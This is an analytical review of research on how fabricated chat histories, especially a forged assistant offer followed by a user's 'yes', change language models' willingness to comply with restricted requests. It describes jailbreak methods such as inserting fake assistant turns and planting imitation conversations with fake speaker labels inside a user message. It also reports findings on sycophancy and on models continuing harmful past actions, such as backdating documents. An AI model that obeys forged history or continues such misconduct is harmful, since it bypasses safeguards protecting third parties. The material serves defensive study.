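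Withdrawing the offer should remove its effect. In the invented library example, if the assistant takes the offer back before the user replies and the user asks for the record anyway, disclosure should fall from 30 in 100 to near 4 in 100, the rate for a direct request. But if the assistant withdraws the offer by saying that it can't share other people's loans, that refusal could itself lower disclosure. A neutral reason, such as maintenance on the loans system, would make the test fairer.

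A declined offer is another useful comparison. Suppose the user says "no, thanks" and later asks for the record after all. The history still contains a message in which the assistant seems willing to disclose it, but the assistant has no accepted offer to fulfill. The turn-taking hypothesis therefore predicts little compliance pressure. If disclosure stays near 30 in 100, the assistant's apparent willingness probably matters more than the user's acceptance.

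When a model does refuse, its refusal should look like backing out of an offer. "I'm sorry, but I can't" would be weak evidence, because people usually refuse by saying they are unable to, and a model may say the same after a direct request. "I shouldn't have offered that" would be stronger. But any coherent writer might explain a contradiction with an earlier message, so testers could compare these refusals with those that follow a different fabricated message, such as one in which the assistant states that loan records are open to everyone. To refuse there, the model would also have to contradict itself, but it would have no offer to withdraw.

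How well the offer fits the conversation might also matter. Curl (2006), in *Offers of assistance*, found that offers in telephone calls were either the caller's reason for ringing or a response to a problem that came up during the call. Speakers also worded their offers differently depending on how openly the other person had mentioned the problem. The library assistant's offer follows a question about opening hours and solves no problem that anyone has raised, so it would sound strange from a human librarian. If models have learned how people make offers, an offer that meets no need should have less effect than one that does.

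Finally, the progressivity and commitment explanations differ on whether it matters who made the offer. Suppose the chat history shows a human librarian making the offer and then handing over to the assistant. If the pressure comes from an unfinished exchange, it should remain, just as the boy at dinner could answer for his father. If it comes from commitment, it should be weaker, because the assistant promised nothing. However, a librarian may seem to have the authority to grant access, which could raise disclosure for an unrelated reason. An offer from another chat assistant with the same instructions would avoid that problem.

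## How could a language model learn these conversational norms?

If chat models tend to carry out accepted offers, they must have learned to do so in training, because developers don't program this behavior in. Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training could all have contributed.

### Yes and no in transcripts

A model in pretraining learns from frequencies, and some useful counts come from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. In 1997, linguistics students at the University of Colorado labelled what each utterance was doing in 1,155 of these conversations, which lasted about five minutes each. Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca (1997), in *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation*, give totals for 197,489 utterances, including these:

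| What the speaker does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees or accepts | "That's exactly it." | 10,820 |
| Rejects | "Well, no" | 338 |
| Answers "yes" | "Yes." | 2,934 |
| Answers "no" | "No." | 1,340 |
| Gives a dispreferred answer | "Well, not so much that." | 205 |
| Makes an offer or commitment, or raises an option | "I'll have to check that out" | 109 |

Speakers agreed or accepted 32 times as often as they rejected something, but they answered "yes" only about twice as often as "no". The larger ratio probably reflects how readily people agree with each other's opinions. It is weak evidence about how people respond to offers, because only about 65 of the utterances, or one in 3,000, were offers. In a sample conversation, for example, two callers discuss whether families really need two cars, which gives neither of them a reason to offer anything.

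The project was meant to improve speech recognition. If a program can predict from the conversation so far that an answer is probably coming, it is more likely to recognise the words. The idea that a machine could learn conversational sequences from counts is therefore much older than chat models.

The students worked from written transcripts, which Jurafsky and colleagues admit made their labels shallower than if they had listened to the recordings. They could still pick out dispreferred answers from the words alone. A words-only transcript of Bea's refusal in the coffee call would lose the breath and the half laugh but keep "Well", the thanks and the ad in the paper. Other exchanges would become puzzling. Without the silence after "Can you walk?", the speaker who then asks whether it would be too hard would seem to ask twice for no reason.

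Text also omits much of people's compliance with requests. A transcript of the videos that Rossi and colleagues studied would include nearly all the refusals, because those were spoken, but would leave out the many favours that people did without speaking. Text does preserve the order of turns if it shows who is speaking, and the turn-taking hypothesis depends mainly on that order.

Even when people accept a proposal in words, many acceptances are easy to miss. The 1996 paper *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* describes how people treat a proposal as accepted when the other person gives no sign of rejecting it or needing clarification. Someone who hears "I'll start with the kitchen" and replies "the paint is in the garage" has accepted without saying so, and a count of "yes" and "okay" would not include that reply.

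### What models pick up from conversation

There is good evidence that models adjust to the conversation they are in. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave GPT-4o 17 personas with different ways of speaking and had pairs of them discuss what makes a day good. The researchers took grammatical constructions from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half. For comparison, they looked for the same constructions in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

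For a construction of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match between GPT-4o personas by about 22%. The same method gave about 26% for human speakers in Switchboard. The personas kept growing more alike as they talked, although nobody had told GPT-4o to adapt.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in radio interviews, film scripts and everyday conversations written by English learners. The models often adapted to the other speaker more than the original speaker had. They matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely in 62.5% of comparisons and reused significantly more of its words in 79.2%.

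Pretrained models generally adapted more than instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so the tendency seems to start in pretraining. The type of text matters too. Speakers in the radio interviews matched each other's use of eight out of nine classes of function words, such as pronouns and articles, more than expected by chance, but characters in the film scripts did so for only one. Scripts may therefore be a poor guide to how people match each other's wording in conversation.

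Neither study tested offers. A model can match someone's style by repeating what is already in the text, but to carry out an offer it must connect turns that may share few words. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models and people adapt through very different mechanisms. Their results make it plausible that models learn conversational regularities without explicit instruction, but a model could copy a partner's sentence length without having learned anything about conditional relevance.

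Base models seem to learn question-and-answer sequences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) questioned models at different stages of training and had to discard replies in which the model made up its own questions. Base models did this particularly often. A likely reason is that they had learned how a series of questions and answers continues, but not that they should write only the answers.

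### Learning the assistant's part

Instruction tuning teaches the model which side of a conversation to write. A base model can also learn to write the user's side. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the users' messages from 343,951 ChatGPT conversations. The models were better at predicting what users would write when they started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

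In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to make each example reply more probable, given the conversation before it. If x is the conversation so far and y is the example reply, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Suppose a training example contains an assistant's offer, a user's "yes, please", and then whatever the assistant offered. Training on this example makes the model more likely to follow through on an offer in similar exchanges. The model can learn this pattern without a concept of promising if the training data contains enough such examples and few in which the assistant refuses after the user accepts.

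Assistants make many such offers. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) gives the example "Would you like me to rewrite the full function for you?" and classifies such closing offers as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains about "a dangling question at the end of every turn". MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes offers to reveal a "life changing hack" and attributes them to a desire to increase engagement. Some developers explicitly ask for suggestions, as in a *DiscoverLLM* (2026) system prompt that tells the assistant to provide "potential next steps". The habit can also change quickly. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT had stopped adding these questions.

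Public chat logs give a rough idea of how users respond. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, sampled English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used language models to find cases in which the assistant proposed how it would proceed, leaving out advice for the user to carry out. Among 9,410 assistant turns that received a reply, they found 395 proposals:

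| User's response | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the proposed activity without saying yes | 163 | 41% |
| Ignores the proposal | 96 | 24% |
| Changes the proposal | 85 | 22% |
| Accepts explicitly | 29 | 7% |
| Rejects | 14 | 4% |
| Accepts within limits | 8 | 2% |

Users accepted 200 proposals in some form and rejected 14. But an explicit, unlimited "yes" followed only about 3 in every 1,000 assistant turns. Users mostly lead the conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts WildChat's user messages into five types, and two, opening requests and new requests, make up 67%. Another 31% ask for the same thing again, and about 1% give positive feedback. The scheme has no separate category for accepting an offer.

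Chen and colleagues counted what users did after a proposal, but not how often the assistant then delivered. It is fairly safe to assume that it nearly always did after a "yes", because assistants rarely offer what they would refuse to provide. A rare sequence can still strongly affect a model if it almost always ends the same way.

Synthetic conversations may contain more acceptances than real ones, because models that play the user tend to be too cooperative. Developers can have a model write both sides of a training conversation, as ChatGPT did for the UltraChat dataset. Naous and colleagues tested models in the user's role with 2,000 conversations in which the user asks a factual question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests something else, such as exploring unusual instruments. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to the original question in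 71% of cases, compared with 95% for a model trained on real users' messages.

In another simulation, *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), GPT-5-mini played a user whose assistant kept proposing things to do. The simulated user accepted 72% of Claude's proposals immediately and rejected 8%. When the proposals came from Gemma, a Google model, it looked for more information first in 75% of cases, so simulated users don't accept everything. The WildChat figures cover different kinds of proposals, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, synthetic training conversations could contain an offer followed by acceptance and delivery far more often than real ones do.

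Models may also learn to act on an assistant's proposals without learning to wait for the user to agree. Chen and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as always registering the user for in-person sessions, and a chance to apply it comes up in a later conversation. With the earlier conversations available in full, DeepSeek-Flash applied the arrangement without asking in 60% of cases when the user had explicitly agreed to it and in 47% when the user had ignored the proposal.

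The difference is about five scenarios out of 40. If acceptance affected the model as much as it affects people, the gap would probably be larger. But acting on a standing arrangement weeks later is a different task from delivering something in the next message, when the "yes" is recent and there is nothing else to respond to.

### Does preference training reward agreement?

Preference training could strengthen the habit if the people or models that compare replies favour the more agreeable one. The closest evidence is on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.

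Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of measures of how far a reply protects the user's self-image, in *Social Sycophancy*. They applied it to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, which record the replies that raters chose. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to avoid recommending real action. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than giving in on substance, and manner has less to do than substance with whether a model carries out an offer.

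*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, also found a weak preference for agreement. It compared how strongly the preferred and rejected replies supported what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

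Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Similarly, if nearly all the accepted offers in the training data are harmless, a model may learn to deliver whatever was offered.

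Automated judges can add to the pressure. In the same study, the researchers trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

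Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy anyway. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Averaged across the models, their results were:

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
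| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the increase in the last two behaviours came with instruction tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Base models abandoned correct answers most often, and models did so less after instruction tuning, so "sycophancy" covers tendencies that develop differently. None of these tests measured whether a model carries out an offer it should refuse, and a model that flatters people can still be strict about library records.

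The conversation so far also affects how much a model agrees. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts in which the Reddit community had judged the asker to be in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the asker was at fault. When the model was given a summary of a student's past chats, the rate rose by 45 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 on Claude Sonnet 4. The chats themselves had smaller effects (12 and 2 points), and neither the summary nor the chats significantly affected GPT 5.1.

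Even chats unrelated to the student raised the rate by 15 points on Llama 4 Scout, although the researchers had to exclude 55% of these histories because the model responded with gibberish. In contrast, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that long analytical text made inappropriate agreement slightly less common. A fabricated history could therefore make a model more or less agreeable even if it contains no offer.

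### Why an offer suggests permission

A model could also follow its own past offers without having learned any social norm. Assistants mostly offer things that they may provide, so an offer in the history is evidence that the request is permitted. Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is:

P(permitted | offer) = P(offer | permitted) × P(permitted) / P(offer)

Here P(permitted) is the probability that the request is permitted before one knows about the offer, and P(permitted | offer) is the probability afterwards. Suppose that 5% of requests of some kind are permitted, and that assistants offer such things in 20% of permitted cases and 0.1% of forbidden ones. These numbers are invented. Among 100,000 cases, they give:

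| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Cases with a genuine offer | 1,000 | 95 |
| Cases with an offer, once some people fabricate them | 1,000 | 4,845 |

With genuine offers only, 1,000 of the 1,095 cases with an offer are permitted, so an offer raises the probability of "permitted" from 5% to about 91%. An offer is such strong evidence because assistants make one 200 times as often in permitted cases as in forbidden ones.

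Now suppose that fabricated offers raise the rate of offers in forbidden cases from 0.1% to 5.1%. Offers then appear in 5,845 cases, of which the same 1,000 are permitted, so the probability that a request with an offer is permitted falls to about 17%. An offer is now only about four times as common in permitted cases as in forbidden ones. It is still some evidence that the request is permitted, but the request is probably forbidden.

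If almost all offers in a model's training conversations are genuine, matching the frequencies in that data will lead it to treat an offer as strong evidence of permission, even if it never does this calculation. It will then give a fabricated offer equal weight, because the text looks the same. This can lead to errors when the conversations it receives don't resemble the ones it learned from.

This effect should be strongest when the rules are unclear. If the library's explicit privacy rule lowers the initial probability of "permitted" to 1 in 10,000, an offer with the same 200-fold ratio raises it to only about 2%. A model that weighed the evidence this way would still refuse, so if it disclosed the record, there would have to be another cause.

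The calculation also leaves out the user's "yes, please". The turn-taking hypothesis depends on that acceptance, but it gives the model no further evidence that the offer was permitted unless users accept permitted offers more readily than forbidden ones.

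## How much do fabricated histories change what models do?

Experiments can show whether models act on fabricated offers. Russinovich and Salem's experiment from March 2025 is still the closest to the library example because its histories contain both an offer and a "yes".

### An offer and an acceptance

Russinovich and Salem chose 11 restricted tasks and wrote a short history for each. The fabricated assistant turn contained general text about the sensitive topic, a statement that the assistant was ready to provide more, and a yes-or-no question offering the restricted material. The user then said yes. They ran each history five times on each model, checked the outputs by hand, and counted a task as a success if the model produced the material at least once.

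Nearly all the models complied on most of the tasks. Meta's two Llama 3.1 models complied on all 11, and OpenAI's o1 complied on six. Both of the older Llama 2 models resisted every task.

Counting any success in five tries gives higher figures than an ordinary compliance rate would. If a model complies with probability q in each try, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

In the invented library example, the assistant discloses the record in 30% of runs after the fabricated offer, so in a set of five runs it would disclose the record at least once about 83% of the time. The 4% rate for direct requests would become about 18%, so a model with that rate on all 11 tasks would comply at least once on about two of them without any compliance pressure. The real rates were probably much higher than this, because Russinovich and Salem report that most of the successes came on the first try.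 If every task had the same success rate per run, that rate would have to be nearly 50%.

A bigger problem is that Russinovich and Salem don't report what the models did when asked directly. Without that baseline, nobody can calculate the compliance pressure. Developers train models to refuse the dangerous tasks on the list, so direct requests for those would probably mostly fail. But the list also includes a profane rant and a story with a fight, which many models would probably write if asked directly.

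Llama 2's resistance is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that refuses almost everything would get the same score as one that recognises forged offers. Testers would have to check separately whether a model recognises forgeries, as Wang and colleagues did by asking models whether their earlier messages were genuine.

The experiment also has no version without the offer, and none in which the user replies with something other than "yes". It therefore shows the effect of the whole history but can't isolate the effect of offer and acceptance. The models may have complied because the user had accepted an offer, but the text about the topic or the assistant's apparent willingness could have had the same effect. The turn-taking hypothesis predicts that compliance would fall if testers removed only the offer or only the acceptance.

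Russinovich and Salem also noticed that a model that had provided restricted material on one topic could become more willing to discuss related ones. They give no figures for this, and it would be a different effect from that of a fabricated history, because the model really did write the earlier material.

### Histories without an offer

Fabricated assistant turns can influence a model without offering anything. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked chat models whether they agreed with stereotypes about demographic groups, then asked again after adding two fabricated exchanges in which the assistant had agreed with statements on the same topic. Average agreement by Vicuna, an open model based on Llama 2, rose from 7% to 69%, an increase of about 30-fold in the odds of agreement.

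Vicuna is an old model, and Wei and colleagues suspected that one version of it had weaker safety training than the others they tested. The figure is therefore a poor guide to current models. But it shows that a record of agreeing can be enough to produce more agreement, at least in a model with weak safety training, even though nobody has offered or accepted anything.

The researchers also tested a method available to people who can't edit the history, such as users of a chat app. They put an imitation conversation with invented speaker labels inside a single user message, then asked the model to repeat its latest reply. With the best labels they found, GPT-3.5 repeated the reply from the imitation conversation instead of the one in the real history in 98 of 100 tests.

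A model can mistake part of a user's message for conversation history, even when users can't change the real history. This complicates a reassurance from Russinovich, who wrote in a Microsoft blog post about the experiment that the method doesn't work on systems such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which store the conversation on their own servers.

The labels made a difference. When Wei and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, the planted text notably affected agreement with stereotypes in only one model, Vicuna-13B. Contextual priming studies of restricted requests also suggest that form matters. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the same content worked best as separate turns, less well as one block of text, and worst as a direct request. Conversational form therefore seems to increase the content's effect, as the turn-taking hypothesis requires. But the same would be true if models simply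 gave more weight to text they identified as their own.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues came closer to an offer. They started with a crude command to ignore the rules, then added a fabricated exchange in which the assistant agreed to help, and finally added sample answers as well. For each version, they asked at least 100 restricted questions and counted the replies that contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "sorry":

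| Model | Command only | With fabricated agreement | With agreement and sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 66% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 2% | 26% |
| InternLM 7B | 1% | 83% | 88% |

The fabricated agreement had a very large effect on Vicuna and InternLM and almost none on the other three. If models learn from human conversation to honour commitments, it is odd that some small models from the same period do so most of the time and others hardly ever. Differences in safety tuning could explain this, since strong enough refusal training might cancel the effect of the agreement.

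A longer history also isn't always more effective. The sample answers lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 66% to 37%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the harmful text in the samples may have triggered refusals. Their counts are rough, however, because a useless reply counts as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, and a reply that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal.

Commercial models have differed just as widely. In *Automating Deception* (2025), including the earlier conversation raised GPT-4o mini's compliance in one category from 0.7% to 33.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 0.1% of cases on average even with that history.

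### A harmful past and an instruction to stay consistent

AI agents often choose their next step after reading a long log of earlier actions, some of which may come from another model or from an attacker. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether a log of harmful actions is enough by itself to make a model continue the harmful behavior. It covered 17 models and 100 invented scenarios from ten fields, including finance, healthcare and the media.

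Each scenario lists three harmful actions that have already happened and gives the model four ways to continue, two safe and two harmful. In one, a student has joined a private chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and built a study plan around it. The model can tell the instructor, hand the material over for an official ruling, keep using it quietly, or share some of the answers with other students.

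Under the neutral instruction, the model simply had to choose an action. In another version, Rodríguez Salgado added a sentence telling it to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. Further runs kept this sentence but replaced some or all of the harmful past actions with safe ones. Four of the strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, chose a harmful action this often:

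| | Neutral instruction | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Three safe past actions | Not tested | 7% or less |
| Three harmful past actions | 0% | 91–98% |

Under the neutral instruction, models given the harmful past made no harmful choices in 400 answers. With only 100 answers per model, the true rate for any one model could be as high as about 3%. But Rodríguez Salgado also ran Sonnet 4.6 another 300 times with the options in different orders, and it made only one harmful choice.

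The instruction to stay consistent did little by itself either. When it followed three safe actions, none of the 17 models chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. Only the combination of the instruction and a history of harmful actions had a large effect on the four strong models.

This is evidence that a fabricated past alone is not enough to override safety training. Something must also make the model treat that past as a guide to what it should do next, and in these scenarios an explicit instruction did so. The user's "yes, please" in the library exchange might have a similar effect, but History Anchors can't confirm this because its scenarios contain no offers.

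The result may also be due as much to obedience to the system prompt as to the fabricated history. Rodríguez Salgado put the sentence in the system prompt, which models learn to treat as authoritative, so a model that continued the misconduct was following instructions. Developers could easily write a similar instruction for innocent reasons. For example, a library might tell its assistant to stand by what it has already told patrons, so that nobody gets two different due dates. If someone then fabricated an earlier turn in which the assistant offered to disclose a neighbour's loans, the instruction could make the assistant more likely to disclose them.

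### How much misconduct it takes

Rodríguez Salgado kept the instruction in place and varied how many of the three past actions were harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made harmful choices 4% of the time when all three were safe and 100% of the time when one was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one harmful action and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one, then rose to 76% with two.

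Some models did more than continue the earlier misconduct. In one scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor asks for the raw data. When told to stay consistent, 13 of the 17 models made a harmful choice. Nine of those 13 chose the worst option, backdating a document to make the exclusions look planned.

Smaller models from the same companies were less affected. When given three harmful past actions and the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a harmful action in 14% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 mini in 22% and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suspects that stronger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, including bad patterns. But choosing a small model wouldn't always help. In a scenario about concealing an outbreak of infections, the instruction led every model except GPT-5.4 nano to make a harmful choice.

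The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because each model answered each scenario only once per condition. Rodríguez Salgado tested histories with three harmful actions again in a set of runs that varied the number of harmful actions. This time, Opus 4.7 made harmful choices in about 70% of scenarios instead of 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 5% instead of 22%. Rodríguez Salgado interprets the lower Opus figure as a sign that this model responds more gradually to a harmful past. However, both runs seem to have tested the same condition, so the difference looks more like instability in the measurement. Opus 4.7's drop between runs is still small compared with its rise from 0%.

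The test also differed from a fabricated chat in important ways. Rodríguez Salgado described the past actions in the user's message rather than in assistant turns, so the models did not see a false record of their own words, which they might have given more weight. The models also had to pick one of four actions and could not explain a change of course. Reasoning was switched off where the provider allowed it, and it is unclear whether reasoning would have made them more careful or better at justifying the pattern. The 0% result therefore doesn't show that fabricated assistant turns are harmless on these models.

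### Models that needed no such instruction

Several other models often chose harmful actions under the neutral instruction:

| Model | Harmful choices after a harmful past |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34% |

For these models, a harmful past may have been enough by itself in many scenarios, but part of the effect came from the order of the options. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them, the rate of harmful choices fell from 76% to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 48% to 42% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Half of the options were harmful, so a model choosing at random would have a rate of 50%.

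It is also unclear how much of the remainder was due to the past actions, because Rodríguez Salgado did not run the neutral instruction with safe past actions or with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made harmful choices only 4% of the time after three safe actions. This suggests that past actions matter a great deal, though the instruction to stay consistent in those runs would also have pushed the model towards safe choices.

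*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) also reports that an actor's earlier moral behaviour systematically shifts a model's later choices. It notes that people don't always repeat what they did before. Someone who has behaved badly may try to make up for it, and someone who has behaved well may feel entitled to be selfish. A fabricated misdeed could in principle make a model more careful, but the four strong models in History Anchors already chose harmful actions 0% of the time, so their choices between safe and harmful actions could not have shown this effect.

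### The newest models

No published study appears to have replicated the Microsoft experiment on models from late 2026. Jordan's experiment did include Claude Opus 5, but its histories contained no fabricated offers.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model it compared. In each one, an AI investigator probed the model under test, and another AI model judged its behaviour. The investigator could insert fabricated assistant turns, and one score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures concerning behaviour after it inserted harmful ones. "Prefill" here refers to complete turns rather than unfinished replies.

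Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5, but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In June 2026, Anthropic had also reported a small increase in prefill susceptibility from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 did better on most alignment measures. Newer models are therefore not always more resistant to inserted text.

These scores rank the models but don't measure compliance pressure, because Anthropic gives no matching scores without the inserted turns. In some investigations, the investigating model also wrote part of Mythos 5.1's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do, so the scores could overstate what an outsider could achieve by fabricating messages alone.

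Anthropic also measured how readily models accept claims of permission that they can't verify. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5. This could matter for the library assistant, because a fabricated offer may make it seem that someone has already approved the disclosure.

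## Is the cause turn-taking or something else?

No published experiment has isolated the effect of an accepted offer, so the results so far fit several explanations besides turn-taking. A model might comply because the user's last message contains nothing objectionable, or because its safety tuning mostly affects the first few words of a reply. It might imitate its earlier messages, or give special weight to anything that seems to come from the assistant. It might also take the offer as a sign that the request is allowed.

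### A "yes" with nothing to refuse

Safety tuning trains a model on forbidden requests paired with refusals. If the forbidden request is nearly always in the latest user message, the model may learn to base its refusals almost entirely on that message. It would then not refuse "Yes, please", because those words are harmless.

Research on models' internal states makes this plausible. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the template's markers. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions clustered together even when the model went on to comply. At the end of the input, hidden states clustered by whether the model went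 on to refuse or comply. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

Zhao and colleagues worked with single requests. In the library exchange, the user's message ends with "please", so any sign of harm at that point must come from earlier text. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether such information carries over. They ran harmful and harmless conversations through three small open models and measured how well the hidden states at the end of the latest user message separated the two. The separation was clearest when the model had the whole conversation, and generally weaker when it had only the latest message or the conversation compressed into a single message.

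These models evidently used more than the latest message. But the signal for harm was only weakly related to the signal for whether an attempt succeeded, which Husieva and Alvarez used as a stand-in for refusal. Training may have tied refusal to openly forbidden requests, even though the model also detects harm that builds up gradually. The harm signal may partly reflect the style of each attack method, though, because the harmful conversations came from three automated methods and a signal learned from one worked less well on the others.

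Behavioural results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Jordan used the same final message in every condition, and Wei and colleagues repeated their full question after the fabricated exchanges, yet both found that the conversation history had large effects. The wording of the latest message can't explain either result, but if a bare "yes" does work better than a full request, the wording could still explain why.

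Discussing the topic beforehand seems to matter less. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which develops a method for making refusals more constructive, uses a detector for the model's internal refusal signal. The detector responded to 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question and answer on the same topic.

### The first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that safety tuning mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment. A tuned model is much more likely than its base model to open with "Sorry". If the reply opens with a few compliant words, the tuned model continues much as the base model would.

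According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one reason is that language models tend to continue a reply the way it began. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one compliant reply, and measured the probability that two base models assigned to each successive token of the replies. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens. A base model can therefore already finish a refusal once it has started one, which leaves training little to teach it about the later words.

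The loss from supervised fine-tuning shows why. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token a score. If the correct token has probability p, its contribution to the loss is −log p, and training pushes its score up in proportion to:

push = 1 − p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.02 and, after "Sorry, I", continues with "can't" with probability 0.9. The push is 0.98 on "Sorry" but only 0.1 on "can't", so most of the learning happens at the start. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens become almost certain, which is an idealisation, since they count a probability of about 0.5 as high for ordinary text.

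Shallow alignment explains prefills well, because a prefill skips the words that safety tuning changed most. After a fabricated turn, the model still has to write those words itself, so something else must make "Sorry" less likely. Shallow alignment explains only why a small change in the opening has such a large effect. The offer may make the model just a little more likely to begin with "Here", but once it does, the list of the neighbour's books will probably follow.

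Later research suggests that the model's internal processing also plays a part. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's assessment of harm persists throughout its reply, and that researchers can read it partway through by inserting the markers that open an assistant message. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety tuning, can suppress the signals for harm and refusal before the model generates anything.

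Training can also change how shallow a model is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but its own model assesses the conversation before deciding. Safety training affected that model throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision.

### Copying the conversation so far

Models readily pick up patterns from examples, which is why few-shot prompting works. Earlier assistant messages can serve as examples even if nobody meant them to. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked at attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As models wrote a reply, they gave unusual weight to tokens at about the same position in their previous replies. The weight on earlier replies grew as the history got longer, while the weight on user messages stayed about the same. Regularly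 clearing old messages raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9.

Models seem to copy earlier replies fairly indiscriminately. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers resembled the preceding reply equally whether that reply was good or bad. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) also found that errors and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next.

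Refusals also tend to repeat. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on series of questions, many of which a model might refuse. On one set of questions, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing the previous question and 33% of the time after answering it. However, the study put similar questions next to each other, so a model could refuse twice in a row because both questions were objectionable.

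When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed and varied only what came before it, the gap fell from 57 percentage points to about 17 on that set, and from 59 to about 5 on another. They ran this check on only one model, using questions it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent persistence came from the order of the questions. Mixing unrelated topics also weakened the connection between one reply and the next.

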